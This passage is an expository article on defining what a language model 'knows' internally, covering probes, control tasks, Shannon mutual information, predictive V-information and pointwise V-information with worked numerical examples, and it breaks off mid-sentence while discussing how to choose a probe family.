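# Usable information and description length as definitions of what a language model knows internally

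## Hidden states, probes and why Shannon information does not settle what a model knows

Usable information and description length are two families of measures that count, in bits, how much a data set reveals to an observer with limited ability to analyze it. Researchers apply both to the numbers a language model computes on its way to an answer, in order to give an exact meaning to the common claim that a model "knows" something its answers do not show. If the claim is right, a tool that reads a model's internals could catch errors that nobody could catch from the text alone. Otherwise, the tool may only be repeating what it learned in its own training.

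### From text to hidden states to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state or representation, at every token position. Chatbot models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a given position depends only on the text up to that point (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026).

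The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last layer's hidden state at the last position. It multiplies this state by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, write the whole step as softmax(U · LN(r)), where r is the final hidden state, LN is a rescaling and U is the matrix. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

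A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. To build one for truth, an experimenter runs statements labeled true or false through the model, records the hidden state at one layer and one position for each, and trains the classifier to predict the label (the target, Y) from that hidden state. Training changes the probe's weights but not the language model's. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b) from a hidden state h, with A and b learned from the labels. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, adds one or more intermediate layers and can fit more complicated patterns. Nobody knows in advance where the property will show up, so *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for every combination of layer and candidate token position.

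Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) claim in *Correctness Is a Direction* that models "internally distinguish correct from incorrect answers, yet this signal rarely influences their outputs". They averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over fifty labelled questions, and reported that scoring candidate answers along the resulting direction worked better than scoring them by the model's own probabilities. The title of a later version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests that the claim is hard to establish.

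### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

Suppose a probe correctly labels 90 per cent of new statements as true or false. The model may have computed this distinction, or the probe may have computed it from information that almost any encoding of the text would contain.

A probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing about language. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, while its weights were still random. The probes had to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, a much finer grammatical label. With all the available labels, probes on the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. Random weights scramble the words but leave them recoverable, so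 the probes could probably work out which words were nearby and memorise which tags went with them. Probes also recovered neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's labels to 1 per cent, the untrained network's score fell below that of a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

The problem also affects models newer than LSTMs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper compares BERT, a widely studied language model, with 100 copies whose weights are random. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer.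 Training makes a clearer difference for other properties. On a small model called Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and those on the trained model's final layers clearly outperformed those on a version with the same word vectors but random layers. But the word vectors alone already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested the probe instead of the network. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Rules of language don't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives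 their figures for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The grammatical-link task is to find the word that each word depends on.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical link, MLP | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

An MLP probe that learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, or slightly better, offers little evidence about ELMo. Which layer scores higher can also depend on the measure. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate on parts of speech than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

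High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation actually encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a prompt to draw labels out of a language model. The probe reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on a control task and was the worst in the comparison by selectivity, though the paper's other experiments found the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to accuracy on random labels. The representation also contributes, because memorising a tag for each word is easier when the word's identity is easy to read from the representation.

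Some random-label checks are also much weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a probe trained on random labels could not predict a model's final answer better than chance, and concludes that the probe trained on real labels reads information out rather than computing it. But if the labels are random from one example to the next, a probe of any size would fail on new examples, because the training labels contain no information about them. Hewitt and Liang give a word the same random label each time it appears, so their check tests whether a probe can memorize labels.

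A probe that predicts a model's mistakes may be relying only on the topic of the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides a hidden state into a public part, such as the question's topic, which any model could pick up, and a private part, such as whether this particular model retrieved the fact. The visible answer can be just as informative as the hidden state. In experiments where models wrote out their answers, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the answer text matched or beat probes on hidden states.

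### Measuring in bits

Another defect of accuracy is that it ignores how confident the probe was. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, accounts for confidence. If an observer gave probability p to what actually happened, the observer's surprise is −log₂ p bits. The surprise is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 bits for an outcome the observer was certain of. Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the average surprise of an observer who knows the true probabilities.

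Take a large set of statements, half of them true. With nothing to go on, H(Y) is 1 bit per statement. Now suppose the observer sees a feature R that points to the correct label 90 per cent of the time, whichever label that is. The best policy is to give the indicated label a probability of 0.9, and the average surprise drops to about 0.47 bits. That is the conditional entropy, H(Y|R). The saving is the mutual information:

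I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A real probe has to estimate the true probabilities, and its average surprise is its cross-entropy. Two probes can both be right 90 per cent of the time and still have different cross-entropies. A cautious probe that always assigns probability 0.8 to the indicated label has a cross-entropy of about 0.52 bits. An overconfident one that assigns 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.68 bits, because each mistake adds much more surprise. Cross-entropy is never below the conditional entropy, so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. This bound is 0.48 bits for the cautious probe and 0.32 for the overconfident one, while the true value is 0.53.

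Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if probing aims to find out how much a representation reveals about a property, it should estimate the mutual information between them. The best probe is then the one with the lowest cross-entropy, however large that probe is. Hewitt and Liang had worried about whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. On this view, that is a "false dichotomy", because mutual information does not distinguish between the two.

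### No computation adds information

The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory. For any function f,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Anyone who has X can compute f(X), so any prediction that can be made from f(X) can also be made from X. Because a hidden state is a function of the input text, it never carries more information about Y than the text does, whatever the model learned in training.

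If different texts always produce different hidden states, the two amounts are equal, because an observer could in principle recover the exact text from the hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved it for the left-to-right models in common use, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two different prompts share the same final hidden state is zero, and it stays zero after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, so the result can fail under coarse rounding, but billions of comparisons on six actual models found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

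So mutual information is the same for a trained model and an untrained one, and for a model's hidden states and its output probabilities. Hu and colleagues extend the proof to the full list of next-token probabilities, which identifies the prompt just as the hidden state does. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows how to recover the final hidden state from that list, up to a linear transformation. Information drops only when the software picks one token and discards the rest of the list. Mutual information therefore can't help us decide whether a model knows more than it outputs, because it doesn't distinguish what the model computes from the probabilities it produces.

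The result seems even stranger for factual statements. An ideal observer who reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia" knows with certainty whether it is true, so the text carries the full 1 bit of information about its truth value, and so does every hidden state that identifies the text. But all the knowledge of geography is the observer's. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, called the 2020 conclusion "rather unintuitive" and likewise attributed it to the assumed observer, who already knows the true probabilities, which no probe with a finite set of labels can match.

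*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible message and see which one matches, so the encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain one. Yet it is almost useless to any real eavesdropper. Decryption makes the message useful, but because it is only computation, it adds no information by Shannon's measure. A language model's layers may similarly make the information in text easier to use without adding to it.

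Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments showed the gap between an ideal observer and a real probe. They compared BERT's representations, which depend on the whole sentence, with fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word. In English, where the parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits per word, probes left 0.39 bits of uncertainty with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages they tested, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. BERT's true mutual information with the parts of speech can't be lower than fastText's, because a BERT vector identifies its word and so contains whatever the fastText vector contains. The deficit came from the probes, which had too few labels to learn how to use BERT's vectors.

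They concluded from this that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations". The mathematics is sound, but it is an argument against probing only if we accept mutual information as the thing to measure. They made this point themselves and urged the field to define "ease of extraction" instead, but did not offer a definition.

One way to do so is to limit the predictor. Xu and colleagues let the observer use only a fixed set of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define predictive V-information as the number of bits that the best of them can extract. For an observer who cannot break the cipher, the encrypted message then scores close to zero, while the plain one keeps its value. The other way is to allow a probe of any size but count what it must learn as part of a codelength. This is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone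 who already has the hidden states, including the bits for whatever the probe had to learn from the labels. A probe that memorises tags word by word from an untrained network can still reach high accuracy, but every entry it memorises adds to the codelength.

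## Predictive V-information: the bits a limited observer can extract

Predictive V-information, as Xu and colleagues define it, has the same form as mutual information but counts only information that at least one of the observer's permitted predictors can use.

### The observer and its predictors

The definition starts from a prediction game in which an observer gives a probability to each possible value of a label Y, such as whether a statement is true. The observer sees either data X, which in probing is a hidden state, or a placeholder ∅ that carries no information. Its penalty in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

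The predictive family V is the set of predictors the observer may use. Given an input x, each predictor f assigns a probability f[x](y) to each label y. If V contains all logistic regressions, for example, then f[x](true) = σ(w · x + c), where σ maps any real number to a probability between 0 and 1, and V has one member for every choice of the weights w and the constant c. The observer has no other limits. It may know the whole population of examples and pick whichever member of V predicts best on average, so the definition does not account for how hard it is to learn from a few labels.

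Xu and colleagues add one condition, which they call optional ignorance. The observer must always be able to disregard the data. If any member of V can output probabilities P, then V must also contain a member that outputs P for every input, including ∅. Logistic regression meets the condition because its weights can all be zero, which leaves only the constant term.

Without optional ignorance, useless data could appear to carry negative information. Suppose 90 per cent of statements are true and X is an unrelated coin flip, coded as +1 or −1. An observer who sees nothing gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and has an average surprise of 0.47 bits. Suppose an observer who sees the coin can use only logistic regressions without the constant c. The best of these has a weight of zero, so it always outputs 0.5, and the average surprise rises to 1 bit. The coin flip would then carry 0.47 − 1 = −0.53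 bits of information.

The opposite mistake is easier to make in practice. If the predictor without data always predicts 0.5 and the probe has a constant term, the same coin flip seems to carry +0.53 bits, because the probe has learned that most statements are true. Xu and colleagues show that both errors can arise when a family breaks the condition.

With V fixed, the definitions are short:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

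H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

E is the average over the population, and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that members of V can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The V-entropies H_V(Y|X) and H_V(Y) are the best cross-entropies the observer can achieve with and without the data. V-information is H_V(Y) minus H_V(Y|X).

These formulas have no term for how the system that produced X uses it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have 1 bit of V-information relative to the same family, although one classifies every case correctly and the other gets half of them wrong. A high value for a hidden state therefore shows what an outside observer could predict from it, which may differ considerably from how the model answers.

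### How computation creates usable information

The simplest example uses two independent fair coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1. Let Y be a XOR b ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. As *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) explains, neither flip alone carries any information about Y, but the pair determines it. The mutual information between the pair and Y is therefore 1 bit.

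Logistic regression cannot extract any of this information. It gives each case a score z = w₁a + w₂b + c, and a higher score means a higher probability that Y is 1. Whatever the weights, the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the scores for (0,1) and (1,0), which is w₁ + w₂ + 2c. But the matching cases should get low scores, because Y is 0, and the other two should get high scores, because Y is 1.

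Call the average score m, which is the same for the matching cases as for the others. Surprise is a convex function of the score (its graph curves upwards), so moving two scores apart while keeping their average fixed can only increase the total surprise. The best the observer can do is to give all four cases the score m. Its average surprise is then

½ log₂(1 + eᵐ) + ½ log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

which is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit. An observer who sees nothing also has a surprise of 1 bit, so the V-information is 0.

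A linear rule can still label three of the four cases correctly, for example by predicting 1 unless both flips are 0. It then gets (1,1) wrong, and the constraint on the totals forces the score there to be higher than for (0,1) or (1,0). The probe is therefore more confident in its mistake than in either of its correct predictions of 1. The penalty for that mistake cancels the gains from the correct predictions, so the probe extracts no bits despite its 75 per cent accuracy.

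Now give the observer a third number, the product ab.

| a | b | ab | Y = a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is now a linear function of the input. A logistic regression can use the score k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1), which is k when Y is 1 and −k when Y is 0. Its surprise is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ) in every case, or about 0.01 bits for k = 5. The surprise approaches zero as k grows but never reaches it, so the definition needs an infimum rather than a minimum. That infimum is zero, so V-information has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

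The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the multiplication computed a feature that logistic regression could not compute itself. The layers of a neural network can increase V-information in the same way, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information. Processing can also destroy usable information without reducing mutual information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of assigning every sentence its own integer. The integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation does, but BERT's representation is more useful.

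Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast in video. They used 20-frame clips of moving handwritten digits, including a version in which the motion followed fixed rules. In that version, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it can't be used to tell which frames are close together in time. Using V-information, with an image-predicting network called PixelCNN++ as the family, they recovered the order of frames that were fewer than nine steps apart. The estimates were more irregular than for random motion because the network tended to overfit.

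A low value is harder to interpret than a high one, because the network may not have computed Y, or may have computed it in a form that predictors in this family can't use. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, note that a representation can have high mutual information with Y but encode it so nonlinearly that a linear predictor can use little of that information.

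This matters when someone wants to hide information. Xu and colleagues examined methods that process personal data so that a predictor can no longer recover a sensitive attribute such as gender. In effect, these methods minimize V-information for one family of predictors. On three data sets, predictors from other families could usually extract more about the attribute from the processed data than predictors from the family used in training. In one case, the training family was predictors that average the labels of nearby examples, and a small neural network still recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

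### What carries over from Shannon's theory

V-information is never negative. Optional ignorance lets the observer make any prediction after seeing X that it could have made without it, so seeing X can't increase its lowest achievable surprise. V-information is also zero whenever X and Y are independent. For any x, a predictor outputs probabilities that the observer could have used without seeing x. If x has no bearing on Y, none of these can beat the best constant prediction on average.

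Mutual information is the special case in which V contains every possible predictor. The observer can then use the true probabilities, and both V-entropies become Shannon entropies. A more familiar statistic appears when Y is a number, such as a city's latitude. Suppose the observer must predict a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function of X. Its surprise, measured with natural logarithms, is the squared error plus a constant. Without data, the best achievable squared error is the variance of Y. The constant cancels in the subtraction, leaving

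I_V(X → Y) = Var(Y) · R²,

where R² is the share of the variance that linear regression explains. Researchers who report R² for a linear probe are therefore already reporting V-information, apart from a scale factor.

V-information depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is symmetric. For example, modern cryptography relies on functions assumed to be easy to compute but hard to reverse. If V contains every predictor a computer can run in a reasonable time, a message carries nearly all the information about the function's output, while the output carries much less about the message.

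The asymmetry also means that the total uncertainty about two variables can depend on the order in which they are predicted. In Shannon's theory, H(X, Y) equals both H(X) + H(Y|X) and H(Y) + H(X|Y). For a limited observer, predicting the message and then the output takes few more bits than predicting the message alone, because the output is easy to compute from the message. If the observer predicts the output first, it can't do the calculation needed to recover the message, so the total is larger. Xu and colleagues list the loss of this additivity as a limitation, though they suggest that some mathematically simple families might restore it.

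### When a larger family finds less

Adding predictors to V cannot raise a V-entropy, because the old predictors remain available. But V-information is the V-entropy without the data minus the V-entropy with it, so a larger family can extract less information if the first falls more than the second.

Suppose 90 per cent of a set of statements are true, X reveals each statement's label, and the observer can express only three opinions: certainly true, certainly false and fifty-fifty. Without X, the observer chooses fifty-fifty, because being certain and wrong even once carries an infinite penalty. Its average surprise is then 1 bit. With X its surprise is 0, so V-information is 1 bit. If the observer can instead express any probability, its average surprise without X drops to 0.47 bits. Its surprise with X stays at 0, so V-information falls to 0.47 bits.

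The mutual information in this example is also 0.47 bits, so the smaller family's score was more than twice the maximum under Shannon's theory. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) warns that V-information is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information.

Ordinary probes avoid the problem because a logistic regression or softmax classifier with a constant term can match any label frequencies, so H_V(Y) equals the Shannon entropy H(Y). Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) state in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that if both families can model the label distribution, the larger one does at least as well. Since H_V(Y) is also the same for every representation, minimizing a probe's cross-entropy is equivalent to estimating V-information up to a constant, as *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) points out. Comparing two layers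 therefore only requires comparing their probes' cross-entropies.

Under the same condition V-information can't exceed mutual information, and the shortfall has an exact form:

I(X; Y) − I_V(X → Y) = inf over f in V of E[KL(p(·|x) ‖ f[x])].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from predicting with f[x] when the true probabilities are p(·|x). *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls this kind of excess the V-entropy gap. In the XOR example, the gap is 1 bit for logistic regression on a and b, and 0 when the input also includes ab. The gap measures how badly the family suits the data, so it can be large even when the network performs its task correctly.

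### Estimating V-information from labelled examples

Real experimenters have a finite set of labelled examples, not the whole population. Xu and colleagues define the empirical V-information by replacing the population averages with averages over N examples and choosing the best predictors for those examples:

Î_V = inf over f of (1/N) Σ −log₂ f[∅](yᵢ) − inf over f of (1/N) Σ −log₂ f[xᵢ](yᵢ).

They then bound the error. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

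|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4ℛ + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which means that the estimate is close to the true value with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The Rademacher complexity ℛ measures how easily the family fits noise. Calculating it means attaching a random +1 or −1 to each example, finding the predictor whose log-probabilities correlate best with those signs, and averaging that correlation over many draws. A family that can fit random signs can also fit chance patterns in the sample. For many common families, ℛ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

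The guarantee is too loose to serve as an error bar for a typical probe. Suppose no probability falls below about one in a thousand, so that B is 10 bits, and there are 1,000 labelled statements. At 95 per cent confidence, the term containing B alone is about 1.7 bits, which is more than the 1 bit there is to find. Reducing it to 0.1 bits would take about 300,000 labels. The bound also requires a cap on the probe's weights, because logistic regression with unlimited weights can give a correct label a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

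Results can be much better than the bound suggests. In one simulation, Xu and colleagues needed only about 100 samples to reconstruct, using V-information, which of a set of ten-dimensional variables depended on which. Estimators of mutual information also have problems in high dimensions. Estimates from one popular method, CPC, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once, so with 64 examples the maximum is 6 bits. The variance of another estimator, NWJ, grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

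The empirical formula has a serious flaw for hidden states, because it scores predictors on the same examples used to choose them. Hidden states often have thousands of coordinates. When there are fewer labelled statements than coordinates, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The empirical V-information then reaches its maximum whatever the hidden states contain.

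Experimenters train the probe on one set of examples and measure its cross-entropy on another. Hewitt and colleagues explain that training approximates the search over V for the best predictor, and the test set approximates the average over the population. When the labels are categories, experimenters can estimate the entropy without input from the label frequencies in the training set, without training a neural network.

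A trained probe is only one member of V, so its average surprise over the whole population can't be lower than the V-entropy. Apart from chance variation in the test set, the estimate of V-information therefore tends to be too low. A poor result may mean that the family can't use the hidden states, or that training didn't find the predictor that could. With logistic regression, standard methods can find the best fit to the training data, and the remaining error comes mainly from the limited sample. With larger networks, training isn't guaranteed to find the best fit. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used the measure in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* to study how product listings influence AI agents, and explicitly assumed that the trained model was the best one in its family.

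Estimates can be negative, although the true value can't be. For this reason, *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) treats anything below 0.01 bits as zero when testing whether a data set contains usable information, and describes this threshold as adjustable.

Overfitting lowers estimated V-information sooner than it lowers accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After ten passes through the training data, the estimated V-information was at its lowest for every model, while test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had begun assigning less probability to the correct labels well before they began predicting wrong ones. An experimenter who stops training when accuracy peaks may therefore report too few bits.

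To check whether they had enough labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT on growing fractions of SNLI. Using 80 per cent of the training data gave about the same estimate as using all of it. A plateau like this suggests that more labels would not change the estimate, though it doesn't rule out a better predictor.

Even a perfect estimate describes only the data set at hand. BERT extracted about 0.57 bits per example from the second sentence of each SNLI pair alone, compared with 1.06 to 1.31 bits from both sentences, depending on the label. The label is supposed to describe how the two sentences relate, so much of the usable information came from habits of the people who wrote the second sentences. Similarly, if the false statements in a true/false data set contain more unusual names than the true ones, the hidden states will carry V-information about the labels even if the model does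 not represent whether a statement is true.

### Scoring a single example

V-information is an average, but claims about what a model knows often concern one fact. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced pointwise V-information, or PVI, to score individual examples:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Here g′ is the member of V that predicts best across the whole population when given the data, and g is the member that predicts best without it. PVI is the number of bits by which x reduces surprise on this example. Its average over the population is the V-information.

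Suppose half the statements are true. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 0.85 bits. If it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.2, the PVI is −1.32 bits, so the observer would have predicted this case better without the hidden state. The score here is at most 1 bit and has no lower limit. When the labels are unbalanced, the probe can be right and still get a negative score. If 90 per cent of statements are true and the probe gives a true one a probability of 0.7, the PVI is −0.36 bits, because the label frequencies alone would have given the true label a probability of 0.9.

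Very low scores help find wrong labels. One of the lowest in SNLI, −7.9 bits, went to a pair whose first sentence describes a woman laughing and whose second states that she is not laughing. The data set labels this pair as an implication, although the sentences contradict each other. Because the three possible labels are roughly equally common, the score means that BERT gave the recorded label a probability of about 1 in 700. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, also treats negative values as a sign of hard or misleading comments. It splits the data into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model scores a comment it was trained on.

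A single score is more reliable when the data set contains more usable information. On SNLI, scores correlated above 0.80 both between different models and between training runs of the same model. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to CoLA's lower V-information, and expect the correlation to approach zero for a data set that has none. Scores for individual facts are therefore least reliable when a probe extracts little usable information.

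A high PVI also doesn't show why the probe succeeded. Suppose a probe gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a 0.9 probability of being true, for a PVI of 0.85 bits. The probe may give the same probability to any sentence that pairs a country with one of its well-known cities. It would then also give 0.9 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", for a PVI of −2.32 bits and an average of −0.74 bits across the two statements. Someone who tested only the first statement could mistake the probe's score for evidence of knowledge of Australia's capital.

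A fact's PVI also depends on the other examples in the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the review "That was great!" would have a different PVI among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, because the best predictors for the two collections differ. A fact taken alone has no V-information, because its label is fixed and an observer who needs to predict only that label has no uncertainty. For the same reason, the average PVI of a subset, such as all the statements about geography, measures how easy that subset is for a probe trained on the whole dataset, rather than the subset's V-information.

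PVIs for the same example are also not comparable when they come from different kinds of data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found a sentence pair that scored higher after they shuffled its words. The predictors for shuffled and normal text each did as well as possible across the whole data set, and either may do worse on one example to do better on others. So if a fact scores 0.85 bits from a hidden state and 0.30 bits from the model's output, the 0.55-bit difference does not measure what the hidden state adds about that fact.

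## Choosing the observer: which predictors should be allowed

V-information is defined only once a family of predictors, V, has been chosen. In the XOR example, the two coin flips carry 0 bits about their XOR for logistic regression but 1 bit for an observer who can also multiply them. If those flips were a hidden state, two researchers who chose different families could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. Anyone who reports how many bits a model's hidden states contain must therefore also justify the choice of predictors.

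### How much the choice changes the verdict

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried increasingly flexible readers on 72 combinations of model and task. The simplest was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The tuned lens first adjusts the hidden state with a learned affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). The most flexible reader was an MLP probe. The logit lens could read the answer in 61 cases, the tuned lens in one more, and the MLP probe in another five, which left five cases where none of them could.

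The number of cases the MLP probe counted as readable also depended on the use of a control task. On a task about the colours of objects, the probe ranked the right answer in its top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time across six models. But it scored 88 to 99 per cent on a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed, so the paper counted all six cases as unreadable.

The same problem arises when researchers ask whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way. Almudévar and Ortega measure how much of the variance in one representation a permitted map can reproduce from the other, in both directions, and keep the lower share. Suppose both representations have mean zero and the second is the first with every number doubled. The similarity is 0 if the observer may only rotate or reflect the vectors, because predicting the first representation from the second leaves an error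 as large as the first's variance, but it is 1 if the observer may also rescale them.

In all 12,459 pairs of layers compared from 58 image classifiers, similarity was lowest with rotations alone, higher with rescaling added, and highest with any affine map. CKA and RSA, two popular similarity measures that involve no explicit predictor, closely tracked the scores for rotation with rescaling, so researchers who use them are in effect choosing that observer. Layers with low similarity could still be nearly interchangeable. When a learned map fed one network's hidden states into the rest of another network, the second network often kept almost all its accuracy, because its task needed only part of what the hidden states contained. The experiments did not include transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

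Hewitt and colleagues treat the predictor family V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. They deliberately do not name a correct family, and recommend choosing one for reasons outside the theory. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* sorts the reasons researchers have given for their choices into four principles.

### Linear probes

The linearity principle comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). The last layer of an image classifier multiplies its features by a matrix and applies a softmax, so the earlier layers have to arrange the information in a form that this linear step can use. A linear probe measures how far they have progressed towards that form. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains all the information, but a person could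 recognise the danger in time only from the photograph. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error of linear probes fell almost steadily from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block.

However, only the last layer has to be usable by a linear predictor. Alain and Bengio describe any linear separability in earlier layers as a by-product. In a language model, the final linear step scores tokens, so it creates no pressure to keep a separate direction for whether a statement is true unless that helps predict the next token.

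*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends the argument to earlier layers. Transformers also pass information between layers through linear steps, and a linear step applies the same weights in every context. Any feature it extracts must therefore lie along the same directions in every context. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't show that linear steps carry every feature the model uses. Saurez and colleagues exempt the calculation that determines which words an attention head attends to.

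Their experiment shows that a linear probe can miss information that an MLP can use. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual output matrix. The MLP reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new examples, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 per cent. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

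Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a different justification, which also shows that linear probes are not the only reasonable choice. If two models give every token the same score on every input, then under mild conditions an invertible affine map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. The coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and a probe family should be able to extract the same information from both models. Lee and Kondor prove that if the probe's possible scoring functions form a finite-dimensional linear space, the family meets this requirement only when that space consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the degree-one case.

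A degree-two probe can multiply features, which XOR requires. Whether a verb agrees with its subject also depends on a product, because both must be singular or both plural. On this task, using hidden states from Pythia-410m, a linear probe scored an AUC of 0.755, and a quadratic probe limited to a single product scored 0.955. An unrestricted quadratic probe scored only 0.872, even though it could represent the restricted one exactly, because it fitted its training examples almost perfectly but did worse on new ones.

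Full quadratic probes also become very large. For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, a full quadratic probe needs about 8.4 million coefficients per label, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Lee and Kondor's proof covers only the final layer, so other families of predictors may suit the middle layers.

### Probes as strong as possible

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, because restricting a probe can only reduce the information it finds in a representation. They also reject the usual argument for restricting probes, that large ones memorise. Because people who know a language have memorised a great deal, including what its words mean, Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising.

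Hewitt and Liang noticed that an MLP probe often mislabelled words ending in "-s" as plural proper nouns, and suggested that a less selective probe might misrepresent what ELMo had learned. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so simpler ones should mislead researchers more often.

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue that information theory can distinguish a rich representation from a probe that has learned the task, a distinction Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy. They also find that the two sides' methods for choosing a probe are equivalent apart from irrelevant terms, and largely agree in practice.

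The main objection to unlimited probes is that V-information then becomes mutual information, which is the same for every representation that identifies the text. Real probes never reach that limit, but this creates another problem. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* divides a probe's measured cross-entropy into four parts:

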